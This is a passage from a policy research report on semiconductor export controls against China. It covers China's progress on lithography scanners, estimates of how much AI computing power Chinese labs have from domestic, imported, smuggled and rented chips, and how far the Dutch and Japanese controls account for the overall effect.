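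Reliability is usually the hardest part. Running such a machine round the clock for a year "is very difficult", the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna also imports many critical components from Japan, and that supply delays have held its output to about five machines in 2026. If so, Japan could slow China's replacement for Dutch scanners by controlling exports of those components.

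The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when Chinese immersion scanners would make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML needed eight more years to launch the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach that scale between 2033 and 2036. A second calculation, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.

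These dates may be too late. ASML took eight years partly because the engineering was hard, but also because none of its customers in 2007 was ready to make 7 nm chips. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and needs more scanners for it. Chinese engineers also know which designs worked, can take ASML machines apart and can hire people who built them. But ASML relied on suppliers that were already the best in the world, such as the German optics company Zeiss, and China has no equivalent. The July news came after the forecast but fits it fairly well, since the study allowed for a 28 nm machine reaching production around 2027.

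### An EUV prototype and a 15-watt lamp

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The engineers used parts from old ASML machines, bought second-hand through intermediaries, and components from other foreign suppliers. A team of about 100 recent graduates was working on copying them. The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

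Several Chinese teams are also developing light sources, which are only one part of a scanner. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source in October 2026. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with another method, and ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. With the same optics and resist, a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer, because exposure time depends on how much light reaches the wafer. Langdao Silex expects to take three to five years to commercialise its source.

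Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts in South Korea doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV scanner within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. The AI Futures Project used two methods to forecast when China will produce 5 nm chips at large scale with Chinese EUV machines, and got dates between 2037 and 2044. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before its customers used EUV in commercial production.

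### The EUV machine that may not exist

According to DutchNews.nl (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component or equipment specially designed for one. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that American officials declined to show evidence, citing its sensitivity, and that ASML circulated an internal presentation headed "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China".

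A complete EUV machine would be very hard to divert. It weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in several cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration by specialists (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). ASML builds few of them and its own staff service them constantly, so the company should notice if one went missing.

ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped. A reseller could have sent EUV parts to China without ASML's knowledge, and Reuters' account of the Shenzhen prototype describes purchases of that kind. American officials might have heard about that machine and mistaken it for an ASML scanner, though nobody has confirmed this. Without evidence from Washington, the allegation remains unproven. Even if it were true, a single machine without ASML's parts and engineers would probably be more useful for study than for making chips.

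### Did Korean companies fill the gap?

South Korean toolmakers don't appear to have replaced much of what China lost. CSET found that every country except China lost market share in dry etching between 2019 and 2024. In dry stripping, a small market for tools that remove leftover resist, South Korea lost almost 13 percentage points of market share, mainly because of the company PSK, while China gained 17. Much of the Chinese share belongs to Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016. Financial News reports that Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools now threaten Korean suppliers' position in China.

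CSET's figures are for worldwide sales, so Korean companies could have gained in China while losing elsewhere. But they couldn't have replaced the most important restricted tools, because no Korean company sells an immersion or EUV scanner. Korean supply is clearer in equipment for bonding memory stacks, but the Dutch and Japanese lists don't cover that equipment.

### Do the controls backfire?

ASML has called American restrictions on its DUV sales to China counterproductive. The argument is that a chipmaker won't risk its yield on an untested Chinese machine unless a ban stops it from buying a proven foreign one. The Chinese toolmaker then gains revenue and, more importantly, a working factory where it can find its machine's faults, while its foreign competitors lose revenue they could have spent on research. Electronics360 calls China's drive to build its own equipment an "unintended effect"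 of the restrictions.

In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a Chinese-made lithography scanner in its factory. In 2025, SMIC was testing one. CSET, which does not sell chipmaking equipment, thinks the controls have "almost certainly" helped to raise demand for Chinese tools.

CSIS replies that China was going to do this anyway. A government roadmap from September 2015, before the first major American chip controls, already set targets for domestic equipment:

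- half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes by 2020
- 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes by 2025
- a domestic immersion scanner by 2025
- a domestic EUV scanner by 2030

Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American controls. CSIS collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. One possible reason for the slowdown is that Chinese chipmakers were spending their money on stockpiles of foreign machines. Another is that the controls of 2022 and 2023 hindered the Chinese toolmakers they were supposedly helping, by cutting them off from American components and experts.

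According to CSIS, China's progress depends more on how difficult a technology is than on whether other countries restrict it. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without any American controls on that equipment. In electric cars, foreign companies such as Tesla trained the suppliers and staff who later helped Chinese competitors. CSIS accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-sufficiency more, but argues that this motivation isn't enough to achieve it.

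The research spending data can't settle the argument. Fast growth before and after a control doesn't show how fast spending would have grown without it, and growth rates tend to fall as companies get larger. The eight companies don't include SMEE or Huawei's toolmaking affiliates, which are working hardest on lithography and don't publish their accounts. Naura's figures include some research on batteries and solar equipment. Research spending also doesn't show whether the resulting tools work.

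Newer data make the argument that the controls backfired stronger than it looked when CSIS published its paper in 2024. Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, according to Yole, and Beijing's requirement for domestic equipment guarantees them a market. But the differences between tools still support CSIS's position. China's share of world sales of polishing machines, which are relatively simple, rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, although neither the Dutch nor the Japanese list covered them. Its share of sales of atomic layer deposition tools, which are harder to make and partly controlled, remained below 1 per cent. Polishing machines aren't a perfect test, because the American rules of October 2022 had stopped Applied Materials from supplying advanced Chinese factories.

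The controls have therefore probably sped up purchases of Chinese tools more than the development of better ones. In lithography, where foreign restrictions are tightest, China missed its 2015 target for a domestic immersion scanner, unless a machine still on trial counts. Without the restrictions, it might have missed the target by more. The present rules still let ASML sell immersion scanners to Chinese chipmakers under licence, so a full ban would give those chipmakers a much stronger reason to use Aishengna's machines.

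### Which tools still have no substitute?

No Chinese company can yet supply a replacement for EUV scanners, or for immersion scanners used in volume production at 7 nm. There is also no good evidence of Chinese substitutes for the best tools for inspection, overlay measurement and atomic layer deposition. The market figures don't separate the deep-hole etchers on Japan's list from ordinary etchers, so it is unclear how far AMEC and Naura have replaced the listed ones.

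In March 2026, senior figures in the Chinese chip industry, including a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and YMTC, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", Tom's Hardware reports. Their proposals for the coming five-year plan, which runs to 2030, include a fully domestic 7 nm production line, but only in trial operation. Such a line would also need Chinese materials, and the AI Futures Project puts the domestic share of photoresist for DUV scanners at less than 1 per cent.

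## How much computing power have Chinese AI labs gone without?

In early 2026, Chinese companies could use AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a seventh of the world's total. About a third came from Chinese-designed chips, and the rest came from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's, that the companies had bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Chinese labs still report a shortage, but nobody has measured how much more computing power they would have had if Chinese factories had been able to buy all the chipmaking machines they wanted.

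### What an H100-equivalent measures

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To compare chips of different strengths, Epoch AI divides each one's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

The Ascend 910C cannot natively do 8-bit arithmetic of this kind, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 989 trillion operations per second. Applying these ratios to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production gives:

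| Huawei chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | 2026 output in H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 380,000 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 160,000 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 330,000 | 0.95 |

The total of 870,000 is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which are on average almost four times as fast as an H100, will provide 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year. Huawei's output is therefore under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Each 910C counts for more H100-equivalents than the newer 950, which has much smaller logic dies.

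IFP's estimate for Huawei is much lower. The Hudson Institute quotes it as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2 per cent of American production. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

Both estimates measure peak arithmetic, which matters most for training. Memory bandwidth can matter more when a model generates answers. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China, has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but may be better at serving finished models, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

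Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its 2026 chips would together have 1.4 per cent of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's and about 0.5 per cent of the arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI does not give a bandwidth figure for all of Huawei's output, but the table implies about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

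Networking is harder to measure with a single number. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current large system connects 384 chips and its next will connect up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. All 72 Nvidia chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In Huawei's 8,192-chip system, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

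Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so the real gap is probably wider than the calculated one. Software can greatly affect performance even on identical hardware. SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 words or word fragments per second from each chip in an Nvidia rack with one program for running models, and 9,228 with another.

### Adding up the sources

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had obtained or could rent chips totalling 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

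**Domestic chips** account for 904,000 of these, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's chips provided over three quarters of that computing power, though many contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and smaller designers supplied the remaining 204,000. These companies' share of chips delivered overstates their share of computing power. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and about half came from companies other than Huawei. But ChinaTalk's figures imply that the average chip from those companies is only about a sixth as fast as an H100.

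**Legal imports** account for another 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000). Nvidia repeatedly designed chips just below the American limits, and the United States then lowered the limits. Nearly half of the legally imported computing power came from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025.

**Smuggled chips** are much harder to count. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allows for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by each one's likely sales. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

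One disputed case has a large effect on the first method's result. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and others, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. These make up almost 40 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

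**Computing rented abroad** is the largest source, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, but also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk started from known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia built with Oracle, and added an allowance for unreported ones. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

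During a large training run, the chips in a Malaysian data centre have to communicate quickly with each other, but not with an office in Beijing. ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese labs can use rented chips for such runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries, is therefore unconvincing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle, as a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), American officials began reviewing Chinese companies' access to offshore computing after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, so they evidently consider it useful to labs.

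Two other figures support the total. The same reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside China. ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models, which also came to about 2.8 million. But its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. The second estimate also can't reveal a shortage, because a lab without enough chips trains and serves less, so its estimated needs fall to match its supply.

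### What changed in 2026

Legal imports could have grown sharply in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory bandwidth. IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could allow imports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. On Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Huawei's own chips.

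Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips arrived in China. In July, Kessler, of the US Commerce Department, called the shipments trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November.

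Nvidia's sales were somewhat larger. It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so perhaps half went to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

At the end of 2026, American policy still allows licensed sales of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. However, Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and that its forecast included no further sales there. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, and that the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks it wants to create demand for Chinese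 chips. Chinese labs therefore went without many H200s by their own government's decision.

Smuggling seems to have continued on a large scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, SemiAnalysis (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) says more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B200s, each drawing 2 kilowatts and equal to 2.5 H100s, the total would be nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

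Part of SemiAnalysis' evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it first ships a server, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argues that many of these are AI servers, because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average. It estimates the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

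At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025. But the customs category also includes ordinary servers, so 550,000 is closer to an upper limit for this trade than to a best estimate. Other smuggling routes would add to the total.

The following table gives all amounts in H100-equivalents. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals, except for IFP's.

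| Source | Total by early 2026 | Added in 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | about 700,000 | about 550,000 | 880,000 (Epoch AI); 155,000–400,000 (IFP, converted) |
| Other Chinese designers | about 204,000 | about 145,000 | about 255,000, if they keep pace with Huawei |
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | under 245,000 | about 40,000 in mainland China by November |
| Smuggling, ChinaTalk | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | – |
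| Smuggling, Epoch AI | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | – |
| Smuggling, from trade data | – | – | perhaps up to 550,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | – | – |

The 2025 figures for domestic chips are shipment estimates converted using ChinaTalk's ratios. The figure for legal imports is an upper limit because it includes H20s and similar AMD chips sold in 2024.

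By the higher estimates, Chinese companies added about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in China in 2026, while Nvidia alone produced 23 million. That addition was only about 7 per cent of the combined output of Nvidia and the Chinese designers. To keep their one-seventh share of world computing power from the start of the year, Chinese companies would have needed to rent well over a million more H100-equivalents abroad.

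### The end of easy renting

A new American rule will make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in November, and it took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026). It is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on shipping chips. Data centres now need an American licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

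Chinese companies had expected the licensing requirement. A week earlier, Reuters' sources said the companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December.

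The rule could not have had much effect on the computing power that labs used in 2026. But if it works, it threatens their largest source of computing power, and they will depend more on the chips that SMIC and Huawei can make.

### When do missing Ascends become missing computing power?

If Chinese companies had made twice as many AI chips by early 2026 and obtained the same computing power from other sources, China's total would have risen by about a third, from 2.8 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The real increase would probably have been smaller, because labs with more Huawei Ascend chips would have had less reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia chips.

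Before the American ban on the H20, China was importing about 45,000 H100-equivalents of the chip a quarter. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the ban, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Not all of this was a response to the ban, since smuggling had begun earlier, and the smuggled chips couldn't fully replace the H20's unusually high memory bandwidth. Still, the amount suggests that buyers who lose one source of chips can make up much of the loss from another within months if they are willing to pay.

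Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost Chinese labs 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, partly to cover the smugglers' risk. A shortage of domestic chips can therefore hurt labs even when they replace every missing chip with a smuggled one, because the same budget buys less computing power. They may also have to use the smuggled chips without Nvidia's technical support.

The national total also hides differences between companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can finance data centres in several countries, while smaller labs have to compete for whatever capacity is left.

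### What the labs report

DeepSeek's founder told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Both men had a reason to stress the shortage, which makes their models look more impressive, but they were also telling potential customers and recruits about a disadvantage.

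More recent evidence is second-hand. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, said in December 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had money for more computing power than they could get (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. In those documents, the lessor is a company that distributes drones, and its supplier belongs to an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

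Domestic chips have not made up for the shortage. When Huawei's 910C sold out in August 2026, Liang of DIGITIMES reported that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace the H200. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would give it about 80,000 H100-equivalents, a large amount for one lab, but the plan depends on Huawei producing the chips.

### Running a model is easier than training one

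A large training run links thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If one chip fails or a connection slows, the others may have to wait, and a software error can ruin weeks of work. Each copy of a finished model runs on far fewer chips, and if one copy fails, the others keep working. Chinese labs can therefore use Ascend chips to run finished models long before they trust them for training.

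According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the chips, the network or the software was at fault.

Since then, Chinese companies have made more progress running models on domestic chips than training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Ascend and Cambricon chips now run leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that developers have started to train some models on domestic chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham asks whether that is plausible and whether DeepSeek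 trained its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, on Huawei's chips.

Meituan's cluster would have had enough arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment (token) in the training data, counting only the parameters that the model uses for that token. Suppose Meituan's model uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trained on 20 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

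If all 50,000 accelerators were as fast as an Ascend 910B and achieved 30 per cent of their peak speed, they could do this in about 11 days. At 10 per cent, they would need just over a month. Keeping 50,000 chips working together is the difficult part, and may be why DeepSeek's attempt failed.

Most leading labs still appear to prefer to train on Nvidia chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China, but doesn't say what the signs are. If so, the shortage of Ascend chips has so far limited how widely labs can offer their models more than how large a model they can train.

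### What has the shortage done to the models?

Chinese open-weight models trail the leading public models by some months. It is tempting to treat this lag as a measure of the controls' effect, but the same lag is compatible with very different shortages. If one group has *R* times as much computing power as another, and the computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year, then all else being equal:

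$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

The rest of the world has about six times as much AI computing power as China. If the yearly growth factor *g* is 4, the expected lag is almost 16 months. If developers also learn to get three times as much from each operation every year, and these improvements reach everyone at once, *g* rises to 12 and the lag falls to under nine months. These growth rates are illustrative, and national totals only roughly indicate how much computing power any one lab uses for a model.

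Better methods can shorten the lag further. Hugging Face thinks the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficiency gains that Chinese labs have published. Those gains would make the shortage look less harmful than it is, because the same researchers could have built better models with the same methods and more chips. American labs can also adopt the published methods, which would lengthen the lag again.

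Chinese labs can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves them much of the computing power that the stronger model's developer used to find out what works. A lab that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader for years despite a severe shortage, but will find it hard to overtake.

A long lag would be no easier to interpret, because a lab could also fall behind through weaker data, fewer experienced researchers or a decision to build cheaper models. Comparisons of public models also leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

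Much of the damage may never appear in a comparison of models. A lab with too few chips can still train one strong model if it runs fewer experiments, limits how much customers can use it or charges them more. Publishing the weights helps too, since users elsewhere can then run the model on their own chips.

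## How much of the effect belongs to the Netherlands and Japan?

The Dutch refusal to license EUV exports has had the clearest effect of any allied measure, though it only began to matter for Huawei's AI chips with the move to N+3. The Dutch rules on immersion scanners and Japan's equipment list have probably had small effects so far. Shortages of inspection tools and foreign memory did the most to limit Ascend production up to 2026, and those shortages came mainly from American rules.

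### Why the shares don't add up

Dutch, Japanese and American controls reached the same factories within months of each other. According to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, the three governments had been negotiating over the controls for nearly two years by October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands wanted to restrict only factories working at 10 nm or below. The United States set its threshold at 16/14 nm without them, and the talks broke down. The three reached a tentative and probably only verbal agreement in late January 2023. A before-and-after comparison of Chinese chipmaking in 2023 therefore mixes the effects of all three countries' rules with the effects of the buying that each announcement set off.

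To separate them, one has to ask what China could have bought if only the United States had acted, if only the Netherlands and Japan had acted, or if all three had restricted the same tools, buyers and services. The answer depends on who else sells the machine. Suppose a Chinese factory wants ten of each of these tools, and each government bans exports by its own companies:

| Who bans sales | Scanner sold only by a Dutch firm | Inspection tool sold only by an American firm | Etcher sold by an American and a Japanese firm |
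|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 10 bought | 0 | 10 |
| Netherlands and Japan alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Netherlands accounts for the whole effect on the scanner, and the United States for the whole effect on the inspection tool. For the etcher, lifting either country's ban would restore the supply, so each country could be credited with the full effect, for a total of 200 per cent. The credit could be split equally by convention, but that split would not measure each country's effect.

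The controls are more complicated in practice because the American, Dutch and Japanese governments all license some sales, and the United States also claims jurisdiction over some foreign machines. The three countries' controls have never fully aligned. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the Netherlands and Japan restrict some tools for particular buyers, but that no US ally restricts all tools and services for the companies on US lists.

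American pressure helps explain why the Dutch and Japanese rules exist, but it doesn't change what they do once in force. A Dutch refusal to allow a scanner's export to Shanghai keeps it out whether or not the United States asked for the refusal.

### What the trade studies found

Economists usually study export controls by comparing trade in the controlled goods before and after a rule with trade in similar uncontrolled goods, or with sales of the same goods to other countries. No such study isolates the effect of the Dutch or Japanese controls on China's output of advanced chips. Several measure trade in chipmaking tools, but their results conflict.

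The largest estimate of what happens when the United States acts first comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Using monthly exports of 32 semiconductor-related product groups from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, the paper compares exports of the targeted products to China with exports of those products elsewhere and of untargeted products to China. After the American controls, equipment exports to China from the other six economies were 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year, higher than the comparison implied. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. American equipment exports did not change significantly.

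American exports did not fall, which suggests that China was not simply replacing American tools with allied ones. China was also building factories very fast, and the method cannot fully separate Chinese demand for particular tools from the effect of the American rules. A stricter version that allows for demand in broader product groups lowers the estimated increase from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent. The increase also became clear only about eight months after the American controls. For the October 2022 rules, that was mid-2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect, so some of the increase was probably buying ahead of the allied controls.

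Another weakness of customs data is that they record where a machine was made, not who owns the factory. Until October 2022 SMIC was using American companies' equipment made in Southeast Asia, according to *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a 2023 brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies. Bonnet and colleagues' figures show a 94 per cent increase for Singapore, and some of those machines may have come from American-owned factories.

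Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, found nearly the opposite. In his data, American and Dutch tool exports to China both fell after October 2022, while Japanese exports did not change significantly. The data end in September 2023, so they include the slump of late 2022 but little of the surge that followed. DIGITIMES reported that in the last quarter of 2022, American tool exports to China fell 50 per cent from a year earlier and Dutch exports fell 44 per cent. The Netherlands did not yet require an export licence for any immersion scanner, so Dutch law can't explain the fall in Dutch exports.

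Only one study isolates the effect of a Dutch or Japanese control, and it covers only the first five months after the control took effect. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi's *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan* uses data from January 2021 to December 2023 to compare Japan's exports of chipmaking tools to China with those to the 42 destinations with simplified licensing. It uses similar uncontrolled machinery as a further check. After Japan's rule took effect in July 2023, exports of the tools to China were about 75 per cent higher than expected from the comparison.

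A licence requirement doesn't make customers buy more. Japanese tool exports to Taiwan were falling at the time, which makes exports to China look stronger by comparison. Japan also records all chipmaking tools under a single customs code, so growth in exports of other tools could mask a fall in the 22 listed kinds.

Studies of companies and patents provide even less evidence about the effect of Dutch and Japanese controls. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared Chinese companies on the American Entity List with unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that a listing cuts revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, without making firms less solvent. The sample covers many industries, and the average is a poor guide to SMIC, which was listed in 2020 and had record sales in 2026.

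*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studies a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. Affected Chinese firms imported less of the controlled goods but raised research spending by 49 per cent and patenting by 41 per cent. Research on the Entity List has found both increases and decreases in patenting. None of this work isolates the effect of a Dutch or Japanese rule, and more patenting does not show that Chinese firms can build a working scanner.

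### EUV: one seller, one licence

The Netherlands could keep EUV machines out of China by itself because only ASML sells them. An American ban without Dutch help would have been harder in 2019. At the time, the United States generally claimed jurisdiction over a foreign-made machine only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, or if the machine was the direct product of certain American technology. If ASML's machine met neither test, the United States would have had to change its rules to stop the sale.

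Up to 2025, the refusal to supply EUV machines probably reduced Huawei's output of Ascends only slightly, because the 910B and 910C are made with a class of process that doesn't need EUV. The effect appears with the Ascend 950, which is made on N+3. An EUV process like TSMC's 5 nm would fit about 20 per cent more logic on each wafer than N+3 does, and would avoid many of the steps that can ruin a die.

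That 20 per cent is only a rough guide to what SMIC lost. SMIC had ordered one machine, enough for research but not for volume production, and might have taken years to master the technology. But with free access to EUV, it could have moved beyond 5 nm by now. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, argue that the controls slowed China but that older chipmaking equipment is now helping it narrow the gap.

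### Immersion scanners: the first rule that worked came late

The American rules of October 2022 were meant to cover immersion scanners but missed all of them because of a badly chosen constant. They set the same 45 nm threshold as the later Dutch rule, but used 0.35 for *K* in the resolution formula instead of 0.25, which turns the scanners' 36 nm into 50:

$$\frac{0.35 \times 193}{1.35} \approx 50 \text{ nm} $$

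Under the American calculation, even the best immersion scanner was too coarse to need a licence. Douglas Fuller, a political scientist at Copenhagen Business School, describes this mistake in *Tech War or Phony War* (2023) and credits the Dutch with a much better rule.

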